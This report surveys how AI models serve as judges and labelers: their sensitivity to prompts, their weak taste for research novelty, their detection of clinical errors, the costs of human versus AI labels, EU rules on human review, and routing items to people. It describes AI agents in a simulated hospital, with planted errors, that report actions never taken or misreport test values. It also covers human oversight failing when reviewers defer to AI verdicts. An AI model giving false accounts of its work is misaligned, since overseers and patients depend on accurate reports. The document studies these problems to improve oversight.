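Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, tested how much the verdicts of six AI judges depend on how the developer sets up the task. They took ideas from submissions to ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference. The ideas treated as original came from accepted papers in the top tenth of their area, where most reviewers had praised the originality and none had disputed it. The ideas treated as unoriginal came from rejected papers in the bottom tenth, whose reviews showed the opposite pattern. In a second set, the team replaced the ideas from rejected papers with ones that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in one pass, given only the name of a research area.

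For the second set, the team assumed that the accepted paper in each pair was the more original one. A computer science professor checked 30 pairs, including 25 that the strongest judge had got wrong, and chose the human idea every time. This took about ten minutes per pair.

One version of the prompt told the judge that conference reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not, and asked which was which. Another asked which idea was novel without mentioning reviewers. On pairs with an AI-written idea, leaving out the reviewers cut GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 percentage points, to below 50%, and changed its verdict on 55.8% of the pairs. Two opposite verdicts on the same pair cannot both be right, so the judge is unstable whether or not the team's assumption about the labels is correct.

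A developer who uses such a judge to compare two AI systems may get a result that depends on the wording of the prompt. When the team compared ideas from a stronger and a weaker model, changing the prompt reversed a quarter to a third of the verdicts on average and moved the stronger model's share of wins by up to 29 percentage points.

Stricter instructions do not necessarily make a judge more discerning. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether the experiments in 1,099 research proposals could properly test their hypotheses. The proposals came from conference submissions with the results removed.

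| | Standard prompt | Prompt to reject unless clearly strong |
|---|---|---|
| Unsound proposals rejected | 26.0% | 80.1% |
| Sound proposals approved | 91.8% | 36.2% |
| Average of the two | 58.9% | 58.2% |

The strict prompt made the models reject more proposals but did not help them tell sound ones from unsound ones. GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal, sound or unsound. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception, and its average rose from about 63% to 69%. The reference labels came from reviewers who had seen the full papers, but the models were also too lenient when Ho and colleagues used labels from experts who had seen only the proposals. With the standard prompt, the models approved 64.8% of the proposals those experts considered unsound.

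### What 6,749 scientists thought

The largest comparison with expert opinion is *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 26 AI models the background and central puzzle of recent preprints, without the hypotheses, and asked the models to propose their own. Authors then rated five proposals based on their own preprint for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their willingness to adopt them. The study collected 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science.

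Three AI judges from 2025 used the same rubric. Their ratings did not correlate with the scientists' at more than 0.35 on any quality, and they clustered in the upper middle of the nine-point scale. Encouraging the judges to use extreme scores raised the standard deviation by only 0.33 points. A judge that gives almost every idea a similar score is little help in finding the few worth pursuing. When asked which of two ideas the scientist had rated as more novel, OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, the best judge on the rating task, was right only 43% of the time.

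Authors are knowledgeable raters, but their view of novelty is partly personal. They found a hypothesis less novel the more it resembled their own, but the AI judges did not normally know the author's ideas. When Bao and colleagues gave the judges those ideas as a persona, it helped in most settings but made Deep Research's novelty ratings less accurate. Missing information may therefore explain some of the gap, though probably not the clustering.

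### Judging AI safety proposals

Choosing research also requires a view of what is important and likely to work. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this judgment on proposals for AI safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, such as why defenses that do well in tests fail after release. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

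The team turned these scores into 92 preference pairs, keeping a pair only if a researcher felt strongly confident about both proposals and had scored them at least two points apart. Claude Fable 5 did best among the models, choosing the same proposal as the researcher 60% of the time. All the other models, released up to August 2026, scored within the range that chance could produce. Other researchers agreed with the original researcher an estimated 77% of the time, or 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

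With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points. Fable 5 may therefore be no better than a coin toss, but chance is less likely to explain why it scored below the researchers.

Fable 5 did worse when both proposals answered the same question. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a question. Under the rubric, judges were not supposed to concentrate on how well a proposal answered the question, but the models' explanations suggest that this drove 42% of their choices on the 18 pairs, compared with 5% on the rest. Removing the question from the prompt raised the models' accuracy on the 18 pairs by 17 percentage points, so some of the gap comes from a mistake that a developer can fix without improving the model's knowledge of research.

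### More time, and access to the literature

The models may have had too little to work with. In Baig and colleagues' study, researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, while the models reasoned for at most a few thousand tokens and had no web search. More reasoning raised Fable 5's accuracy from 48% at the lowest effort to 60% at the highest. But Fable 5 was the only one of the five models tested this way that improved both when comparing proposals and when scoring them one at a time.

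Sternlicht and colleagues tested the objection more directly. Reducing the reasoning effort lowered their judges' scores by at most seven points, and some judges did better with less effort. Adding five abstracts of related work raised accuracy by up to 16 points for some judges but did little for others. They also tested the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at very high effort with unlimited web search. This cost about ten times as much as running Claude Opus 4.6 with the five abstracts, and its macro-F1 was lower, at 0.78 compared with 0.89.

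Search can mislead a judge because finding similar papers does not settle whether an idea is original. In one case, a judge correctly accepted an idea that combined two concepts, but after seeing papers on each concept separately, it dismissed the idea as a combination of existing concepts, although neither paper contained the combination. In another, a judge recognized an idea as a mixture of known components, then called it novel because the papers it received did not include a close match. The judge needs to know whether the search was thorough enough and whether the combination was obvious, and it cannot determine either from a list of abstracts.

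### When the experts disagree too

Experts' disagreement limits what these studies can show about individual ideas. Before discussion, the safety researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time, barely above chance. Agreement was clearly higher, at 68%, only for judgments they made with strong confidence after a discussion, and requiring a two-point difference in scores raised it further. The 77% therefore describes clear cases after a discussion, and does not show that one researcher working alone would beat Fable 5 on an ordinary pair.

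Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions to find out why people had disagreed. In 23% of cases, they had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalize. In 21%, they weighted importance, tractability and novelty differently. In 17%, one person had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one did not know about relevant earlier work. Discussion can quickly correct a misreading or bring up the missed work, but these errors would stay in the data if only one person labeled each proposal.

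Random variation in experts' judgments explains a consistent preference less well than it explains low agreement with an AI judge. If experts chose at random, an AI judge would agree with them about as often as chance predicts, but an expert would be very unlikely to favor the human authors 39 to 7, as one did. A developer who wants to know whether a particular idea is original should ask at least two experts and let them discuss it. To find out whether an AI judge favors one source of ideas, the developer can compare the judge's average preference with the experts' average, even if the experts disagree about many of the ideas.

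### Outcomes instead of opinions

Results seem a better standard than opinions. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) applied that standard to eight machine learning tasks. An AI model proposes an experiment, a separate AI agent writes and runs the code, and the model uses the results to choose the next experiment. The model can use up to 40 hours of computing on one chip. Twenty-four human experts did the same, at least two per task, and the best human attempt on each task served as the baseline.

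In this kind of research, the best AI model has overtaken strong human experts. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved a "compute multiplier" of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half the experts' computing time to reach the same score. Its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'.

This is consistent with the safety-proposal result. Claude Opus 5, an earlier model, scored near chance on the safety proposals yet had a multiplier of 1.12 on four of the machine learning tasks. Feedback probably explains the difference. A model that tries a poor idea in the machine learning tasks loses some computing time but soon sees the poor score, whereas someone choosing between two proposals has to predict which will work. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring on those four tasks, Opus 5's multiplier fell to 0.54. However, the experts had been able to see their scores,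 and with only four tasks, the drop was not statistically significant.

The machine learning tasks also came with the problem already chosen. In political science, Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

Success on the machine learning tasks did not require much originality either. The team used Claude Fable 5, which could search the web, to sort 540 of the models' submissions by whether they tuned, combined or modified known methods, or invented something absent from the literature. It did not label any of them, or any of the experts' submissions, as invented. The finding therefore depends on an AI judge's assessment of novelty.

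A more basic limitation is that outcomes exist only for ideas that somebody carried out. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used later papers as a substitute for outcomes. AI agents read literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the team compared with papers from 2026. The proposals matched the ideas in those papers at only 18% of the rate at which the papers matched one another. This comparison tests how models write proposals, not how they judge them, and it penalizes original ideas that nobody else has pursued. To check whether the unmatched proposals were overlooked opportunities, the team asked experts, who rated them worst. The test therefore still relied on expert opinion for the most original ideas.

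### Judges on unfamiliar items

The study of prompts also shows the risk of validating a judge on one kind of item and using it on another. On pairs of human-written ideas, removing the mention of reviewers shifted Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy by 21 points and GPT-5.4's by about seven. A developer who had tested the judges only on such pairs would have considered GPT-5.4 the steadier of the two, but it was the one whose accuracy collapsed on pairs with AI-written ideas.

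Warning the judges in the prompt not to reward trivial combinations of known methods also made little difference on most human-written pairs, but every judge did worse without the warning on pairs with AI-written ideas. A developer who tested only on human papers would have seen little reason to keep the warning, even though the judges needed it for judging AI-written ideas, their actual work.

AI judges do not always do worse on unfamiliar items. In Sternlicht and colleagues' study, judges that assessed ideas one at a time with the standard prompt did about as well or better on the set with AI-written ideas. Claude Opus 4.6's macro-F1 rose from 0.81 to 0.89. The AI-written ideas may have been easier to recognize as unoriginal than the rejected papers. A developer has to measure performance on unfamiliar items because it cannot be assumed to fall by a standard amount.

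An AI judge that is good on one subject can be useless on another. Bao and colleagues took three of the top-ranked models from RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, and tested them on scientific hypotheses. In 49% of cases, the best of the three, from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, picked the hypothesis that the scientist considered more novel. The team then trained a model on scientists' ratings, and it reached 69% in biology and 64% in social science. The model could therefore learn experts' taste at least in part, but only after thousands of scientists had provided labels for the new subject.

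Unfamiliar items would be less of a problem if AI judges were less confident about them, and there is some evidence that they are. Sternlicht and colleagues asked each judge about each pair six times, in both orders, and recorded an even split as a tie. Ties were more common on pairs with AI-written ideas, and about twice as common for Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. Among the models that judged safety proposals, those whose answers changed more when the order was reversed tended to be less accurate.

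But a judge can also be consistently wrong. The team selected ten cases in which three separate calls to a judge all gave the correct verdict without the related papers and the same incorrect verdict with them. Because the cases were selected for this pattern, they do not show how common such errors are. However, checking only doubtful items would miss these errors, like the confident errors in the TikTok study. Scores near the middle of a scale are not a clear sign of doubt either, because a 6 out of 9 may mean that an idea is fairly good or that the judge could not assess it.

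It is safer to have people label a random sample whenever a new kind of item appears, however confident the AI judge is. If the judge agrees with them well enough, the developer can delegate that kind of item to it. Judgments of originality are harder to delegate permanently, because each new idea changes what the next one has to improve on.

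## When do stakes and accountability call for a person?

A developer may want a person to judge an item because a mistake would have serious consequences. Whether the person is worth paying for depends on how often people and AI labelers make mistakes and how serious those mistakes are, both of which the developer can estimate. A separate argument is that some judgments belong to people even if AI labelers make fewer mistakes.

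### What an error has to cost

Suppose a person charges p_h for a label and gets a share e_h of labels wrong, while an AI labeler charges p_a and gets a share e_a wrong. If each wrong label causes a loss of L, a label costs p_h + e_h × L on average with a person and p_a + e_a × L with the AI. If the AI makes more errors, the person is the cheaper choice when:

L > (p_h − p_a) / (e_a − e_h)

A human label is worth its higher price when the loss from an error exceeds the extra price divided by the reduction in the error rate. Hakimi and colleagues paid 8.3 cents for a crowd worker's label and 0.1 cents for one from GPT-5.2. If the workers got 10% of labels wrong and the AI 12%, the threshold would be $0.082 / 0.02, or $4.10. One error among a million training labels costs far less. An error that makes a platform delete someone's post and then handle the complaint could easily cost more.

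| Person's price | AI's price | Extra errors by the AI | Loss per error above which the person is worth it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.083 | $0.001 | 10 points | $0.82 |
| $0.083 | $0.001 | 2 points | $4.10 |
| $0.083 | $0.001 | 0.5 points | $16.40 |
| $42 | $0.20 | 10 points | $418 |
| $42 | $0.20 | 2 points | $2,090 |

The last two rows use the price of a medical expert's label and the upper estimate for Claude Fable 5. They show that high stakes do not automatically justify using an expert, because experts also cost more.

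Error rates are harder to measure than prices. If people and the AI label separate samples, a developer would have to check about 3,800 labels from each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 10% and 12%. The developer also needs reference labels that are more accurate than either set. If the human labels are the reference, their measured error rate is zero by definition.

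If the AI is more accurate, higher stakes only strengthen the case for using it instead of a person. With the error rates swapped, the AI saves 8.2 cents per label plus 2% of the loss from an error, or $20.08 per label when an error costs $1,000.

People who want to hand important decisions to AI reason in much the same way. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reports that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand authority to superintelligent systems and think that in many cases it should. Proponents argue that once self-driving cars are shown to be safer, for example, people should drive far less. In a February interview that Mills quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, singled out "life-critical, safety-critical cases" as ones to turn over to AI. The cost rule supports this view if the AI is more accurate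 on the cases that matter.

### When one mistake repeats a million times

Under the rule, a thousand separate mistakes count the same as one mistake that an AI labeler makes a thousand times. That is correct only if the total loss is the sum of the individual losses.

Suppose a company needs a million labels, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, and a wrong label costs $5 to fix. If the errors are independent, about 10,000 labels will be wrong and fixing them will cost about $50,000. Suppose instead that there is a 1% chance the AI labeler has misunderstood the rubric and gets every label wrong. The average number of wrong labels is still 10,000. But if more than 100,000 wrong labels would force the company to withdraw a product at a cost of $10 million, the misunderstanding would cost $15 million, including $5 million to fix the labels. The average cost is then $150,000, three times that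 of the independent errors.

People can share a mistake too, as the annotators who followed Hartmann's flawed pronoun rubric did. But in a group, someone may read the rubric differently, and the disagreement is a warning. A second AI model may not provide that warning. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) gives the example of a GPT-based judge that scores clinical text from a GPT model highly because neither model can recognize the errors in it.

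A repeated mistake is cheap to undo if someone finds it in time. At GPT-5.2's price, relabeling a million comments with a corrected prompt costs about $1,000, compared with $83,000 for crowd workers.

### Rare and unnoticed errors

An average error rate also counts all errors equally, even though some do more harm than others. Suppose 10 of 10,000 items are dangerous and missing one costs $100,000, while an error on any other item costs $1.

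| | Errors on 9,990 ordinary items | Dangerous items missed | Overall error rate | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 999 | 1 of 10 | 10% | about $101,000 |
| AI labeler | about 500 | 4 of 10 | 5% | about $400,500 |

The AI labeler is wrong half as often as crowd workers, but its errors cost four times as much. Paying crowd workers to label all the items would add only $820, which would be well worth it if they really were this good at spotting dangerous ones. If the task required medical experts at $42 per label, they would cost $420,000, more than the $299,500 they would save. Experts would be worth paying for only if the developer could narrow the search, for example to a thousand items that included all ten dangerous ones, which would cost $42,000 to label.

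Validation on ordinary data would probably not reveal the problem, because a random sample of 100 items has a 90% chance of containing no dangerous ones. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) recommends testing judges on known errors that range from minor to life-threatening. It rates confusing minor errors with life-threatening ones as a critical failure, because the harm is great and the confusion is hard to detect.

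The longer an error goes unnoticed, the greater the loss. If an AI judge wrongly approves 100 answers a day and each error costs $4.10, the loss is $2,870 after a week and about $150,000 after a year. Users report some kinds of error much sooner than others. A tenant who quotes a chatbot's wrong deadline will probably hear about it from the landlord, but a tenant whom the chatbot wrongly discourages from claiming the deposit may never find out. Kim accepts that replacing people after a successful agreement check may be adequate when stakes are low, but not in areas such as mental health safety auditing, where undetected errors have serious consequences.

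### How AI judges do on dangerous clinical errors

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested which mistakes AI judges miss by planting errors in records of AI agents working in a simulated hospital system, where the agents looked up test results and ordered drugs. Each of the 416 faulty records contained one error and had a correct twin. Six open-weight models judged every record separately. A judge's score was the share of faulty records it flagged minus the share of correct twins it flagged, so a judge that flagged everything would score 0.

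Judges that saw only the agent's final answer scored about 0, and they flagged 56% of the correct records. Judges that saw the complete record scored 0.75 on average. The next table shows the share of errors caught with the complete record, with a program that applies fixed rules in the last column.

| Planted error | Average AI judge | Majority of six judges | Rule-based program |
|---|---|---|---|
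| Wrong patient | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 95% | 100% | 0% |
| Required lab test skipped | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Lab result ignored | 78% | 85% | 100% |
| Action reported but never taken | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Test value misreported | 49% | 35% | 70% |
| All errors, including wrong units | 84% | 87% | 71% |

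Twelve errors fell into the most severe category, which covers permanent harm and death. Five of the six judges caught all twelve. MedGemma 27B, which its developer had adapted for medicine, missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the general-purpose model of the same size missed none. Severe errors were generally easier to catch than milder ones, probably because most of the severe ones were wrong doses. Twelve cases are too few for a firm conclusion, and Ghafouri assigned the severity levels by rule, without review by clinicians.

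The judges were weakest at catching misreported test values. A majority vote caught fewer of them than the average judge did alone, because voting helps only when most judges are right. In nine of the 40 "safe" verdicts Ghafouri examined, the judge noted in its explanation that the reported value contradicted the record but did not treat the contradiction as a reason to flag the record.

No doctors judged the records, so the study does not show whether they would have done better. But a person is not the only alternative to an AI judge, since the rule-based program and the majority of judges together caught 97% of the errors. People would still have to review the warnings, because if 1% of records were faulty, only one in four of the best judge's warnings would be correct.

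Studies that compare AI judges with clinicians show that a judge can agree closely with clinicians overall and still miss dangerous cases. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations on five aspects of safety. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest agreement with their consensus, an alpha of 0.82, but caught only 82 of the 106 cases that the clinicians judged to have "high potential for harm". GPT-5.2 had a lower alpha, 0.78, but caught 90. The difference between the two alphas could be due to chance.

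Clinicians might miss such cases too. Their own alpha was 0.77, and in 63 of their 229 disagreements, one clinician chose "best practice" and another "high potential for harm". Most of the people who wrote the study work for the developer of the safety test, so they had an interest in showing that it works.

Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, found a much wider range among six open-weight judges tested on German hospital texts. The judges caught between 13% and 90% of the errors in letters to patients, depending on the model and prompt. The combination that caught 90% had the lowest chance-corrected agreement with the experts, 0.52 compared with a median of about 0.84, so it presumably raised many false alarms. A developer who chose a judge by its agreement score would have rejected the one that caught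 the most errors.

The main problem with the AI judge in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) was false alarms. It called 44% of 120 clinical answers unsafe, while a majority of physicians called 6.7% unsafe. The judge caught every answer the physicians called unsafe, but there were only about eight, so a judge that misses three in ten unsafe answers could have caught them all by luck.

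*Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports a more favorable result. A judge with explicit criteria agreed with physicians on 93.1% of answers to surgical patients' questions (kappa 0.85). That is a good result for ordinary answers, but overall agreement is weak evidence of how a judge handles the rare dangerous ones. Together, these studies show large differences between judges that agreement scores do not reveal, but not that AI judges generally fail on severe cases. A developer therefore has to test the chosen judge directly on severe errors.

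### Predicting an answer and setting the standard

All of this assumes somebody has already decided what counts as an error. An AI model can help with that decision by predicting what people would say, and its estimates of group opinion are sometimes better than a person's. But a prediction of people's choice is different from the choice itself. Even if an opinion poll could predict an election perfectly, the country would still have to hold the election, because the vote gives the winner authority.

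The same applies to the weights in the deposit rubric. Even if a model correctly predicted that 70% of tenants would approve of those weights, somebody would still have to decide whether tenants' opinions should determine them, whether landlords should have a say and what the other 30% are owed. A prediction also reflects only current opinions, whereas people who decide together can change their minds, as the safety researchers did when they discussed their scores. Amin and colleagues, who make the statistical case for AI estimates, accept that in high-stakes or normative settings, direct participation by the people affected may matter more than statistical accuracy.

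Even a correct forecast that AI will make most decisions would not establish that it should. The public argument over AI and human authority in late 2026 was partly about this distinction. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, describes a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will take over running society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said in a lecture that people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good, and urged the audience to reject it. The lecture became an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), which gives Ball's own views and not necessarily OpenAI's.

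Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as designing a cancer drug, and wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea", so the two rivals largely agree on this principle. Mills also notes that Amodei has spoken of many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

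Amodei's distinction is also useful for data labels, though neither he nor the others were discussing them. Applying an agreed rubric to a million comments is a task, while writing the rubric that determines how a chatbot with millions of users talks about religion or abortion is closer to governing, even though it takes far less work.

### Consent, accountability and the right to a human decision

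One argument for keeping people in charge is that those who have to live with a standard should consent to it, by having some say in it directly or through representatives they can replace. This is a good reason to involve the public, or at least the users, in writing a rubric, but a poor reason to pay crowd workers to apply it. Nobody elected the workers who labeled the TikTok comments, and the commenters had no more agreed to be judged by those workers than by GPT-5.2.

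The argument from accountability is that someone has to answer for a harmful decision. A court can order a company to pay damages, and a medical board can withdraw a doctor's license, but neither can impose anything comparable on an AI model. In his address *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita (30 ottobre 2026)*, Pope Leo XIV (2026) warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personality could obscure human responsibility and leave people who are harmed facing "a faceless entity". In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) advise researchers not to rely on AI labels for hiring, performance evaluation or clinical diagnosis, where the decision requires human accountability.

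However, a company can answer for labels that no person gave, just as a carmaker can answer for a part that a robot welded. Accountability therefore requires a person or organization that is responsible for the labeling process and has the power to stop it, but not a person to give every label.

The person whose life a decision changes has the strongest claim to have a human make it. That person may want to explain their circumstances to someone who can understand them and make an exception. Leo XIV gave the example of people who risk being treated as mere data when their names go on a list of suspects or into a border database. He said that some decisions must never be delegated, and decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under effective, informed and responsible human control.

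A right to a human decision may harm other people. If people get 10% of decisions wrong and an AI gets 5% wrong, insisting on people for 1,000 decisions means 50 more mistakes. Someone who would have received the correct decision from the AI has a complaint too. Supporters of the right can reply that a hearing has value apart from its result, but that reply is weaker when the result is a prison sentence or a missed diagnosis.

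### When required review becomes a formality

In a common compromise, the AI proposes a decision and a person must approve it. Critics reply that approval often becomes a formality. A reviewer with 1,000 decisions to approve in an eight-hour day has less than half a minute for each. At ten minutes each, about what the safety researchers spent on a proposal, the work would take 21 such days. Reviewers may also come to rely on the AI's suggestion. The person then takes the blame for decisions they had no time to examine, and the company may release a less reliable system, believing that a reviewer will catch its mistakes.

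Even experts who review without an AI's suggestion can slip into a routine. In the study with many false alarms, one of three physicians labeled 87.8% of one set of answers unsafe, after labeling only 5.8% of another set unsafe, and gave nearly identical reasons for 79 of 90 items. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* reports that the researchers excluded these labels. They could recognize the problem because they had the same physician's earlier labels and two colleagues' labels for comparison. An organization with a single reviewer can't compare that person's labels with a colleague's.

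This objection applies only to reviewing everything in a hurry. An alternative is to review only the decisions that people appeal. Suppose an AI decides 1,000 benefit claims and gets 50 wrong, and 100 applicants appeal, including 40 of those 50. A reviewer who considers each appeal afresh, and is wrong 10% of the time, corrects 36 of the 40 mistakes and wrongly reverses 6 of the 60 correct decisions. That leaves 20 wrong decisions, compared with 50 without appeals and 100 if people with the same error rate had decided every claim. The reviewer is less accurate than the AI but still improves the result, because the AI's mistakes are concentrated in the appeals.

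The benefit depends on who appeals. If the 100 appeals included only 10 of the 50 mistakes, the reviewer would correct nine and introduce nine new ones, leaving the total at 50. People who do not know that an AI made a mistake, or who lack the time or help to challenge it, get nothing from a right to appeal.

### What EU law requires

Three European Union laws turn parts of this argument into rules.

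| Rule | What it covers | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person | A general right not to be subject to them, with exceptions for contracts, specific laws and explicit consent | May 25, 2018 |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | Complaints about online platforms' decisions, such as removing a post or suspending an account | Qualified staff must supervise the outcome, and automated means alone are not enough | February 17, 2024 for most platforms |
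| AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring and credit scoring | A design that lets people understand, override and stop the system | Originally August 2, 2026 for most systems |

The date for the AI Act needs checking against the current law. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It also proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR to clarify when companies may automate decisions.

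When a company relies on a contract or on consent to automate a decision, the GDPR entitles the person affected to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, a token gesture does not count as human involvement, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The AI Act also requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output.

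These rules govern decisions about people and seldom apply to the labels that developers use to train or test a model. If GPT-5.2 marks a TikTok comment as hostile for a research dataset, nothing happens to the person who wrote it. But if a platform removes the comment because of that label, the writer can complain, and the Digital Services Act requires qualified staff to supervise how the platform handles the complaint. A label can also count as the decision itself. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a lender relies heavily on the score to decide whether to grant a loan.

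The AI Act comes closest to regulating training labels. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to manage their training and test data properly, including its annotation and labeling, but it does not require people to do the labeling. The developer therefore still chooses whether a person or an AI judge labels the deposit preference pair.

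## How can a system decide which items go to a person?

A developer with a million preference pairs cannot decide one by one which of them a person should label. In routing, a program makes that decision for each item, usually in three steps:

1. The program gives every item a score for how likely the AI's label is to be right. The simplest score is the AI's own confidence.
2. The developer sets a threshold.
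3. Items above the threshold keep the AI's label, and people label the rest.

A short formula gives the accuracy of the combined labels:

combined accuracy = AI's accuracy on all items + share sent to people × (people's accuracy − AI's accuracy, both on the items sent)

Suppose an AI labeler gets 85% of all items right. The developer sends 20% of the items to people, who get 80% of them right, where the AI would have got 60%. Overall accuracy rises by 0.2 × 20 = 4 points, to 89%.

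Sending items to people therefore helps only if the score identifies the AI's errors and people do better than the AI on the items they receive. Even when the score identifies the errors, people may not do better, because items that are hard for an AI are often hard for people too, as they were in the 14 political science studies.

Confidence scores can help a developer choose which items to send to a person if wrong labels tend to have lower confidence than correct ones. Calibration does not guarantee this. An AI judge that reports 80% confidence on every item and is right on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives the developer no way to choose between items. The usual measure of how well confidence separates correct labels from wrong ones is the chance that a randomly chosen correct label has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for a useless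 score and 1 for a perfect one. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, calculated this for Jev, a cheap model that returns only probabilities for the permitted answers. It was between 0.57 and 0.70 on six sets of dialogues and written answers, but 0.49 on essays by language learners, which is no better than chance.

### Google DeepMind's fact-checking study

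In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested routing at Google DeepMind on a task with checkable answers. The task was to judge whether each of 1,918 sentences was accurate. The sentences came from responses by Google's chatbot Gemini from late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers rated every sentence, and their majority verdict became the reference label.

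The team built the AI labeler on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024. The labeler split a sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations as evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The team ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the majority verdict of the rest. The labeler's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict, so it ranged from 0.5 to 1.

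Overall, the AI labeler was right on 87.7% of the sentences. The 475 crowd workers were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote, with about five or six ratings per sentence. (The appendix puts the majority at 84.7%, still below the AI.) But on sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, and the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. The numbers of correct labels in this table are calculated from the study's percentages.

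| | 280 low-confidence sentences | Other 1,638 sentences | All 1,918 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels everything | 169 correct | 1,513 correct | 1,682 (87.7%) |
| People label the low-confidence sentences | 200 correct | 1,513 correct | 1,713 (89.3%) |

The formula gives the same answer. People received 14.6% of the sentences and did 10.8 points better on them, and 0.146 × 10.8 is 1.6 points.

Both conditions held. The 280 sentences were 15% of the total but contained 111 of the AI's 236 errors, or 47%. People also found these sentences harder than the rest, but their accuracy fell much less than the AI's. If the team had sent people 280 random sentences, those people would have got about 20 more wrong than the AI, and total accuracy would have dropped to 86.7%.

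The calculation also shows that routing can do little about confident errors. The other 125 errors were above the threshold, so no reviewer saw them. Even perfect reviewers would have raised overall accuracy only to 93.5%. Routing also took a fair amount of labor. At the study's averages, the 280 sentences took around 1,540 ratings and 60 hours of work, or about two hours for each of the 31 additional correct labels.

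Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.62 because it was among the best on the same data they used to measure the gain, which somewhat overstates the gain. A range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, so the gain does not depend on that exact choice. Crowd workers might outperform a newer AI labeler on fewer sentences, so the developer would have to measure the accuracy of both again.

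### What the reviewers should see

The team then tested whether the AI could help people judge the sentences it had handed over, even though it was worse than people at judging them. They used ten separate groups of about 72 crowd workers. One group worked without help. Eight saw different combinations of the AI's search results, selected evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The last saw a "debate", which paired an AI-written argument that the sentence was accurate with another that it was not.

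The table shows individual accuracy on the 280 low-confidence sentences. The figure of 45% is calculated from the other two in its row.

| What the raters saw | All 280 | AI's verdict was right | AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

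Reasoning and verdicts helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. Evidence without a verdict also helped when the AI was right, but did no harm when it was wrong. Search results alone made little difference (68.7%), and raters who saw the debate did slightly worse than those without help (64.9%), though that could be chance.

Evidence was the only form of help that raised overall accuracy by a statistically significant amount. This result alone is weak support, because with nine comparisons there is nearly a one-in-five chance that at least one would look this good even if nothing helped. The team therefore ran a larger follow-up with evidence only. Individual raters got 75.1% of the 280 sentences right, and their majority vote was right on 84.5%. With those labels, the combined accuracy on all 1,918 sentences was 91.3%, two percentage points higher than with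 unassisted raters.

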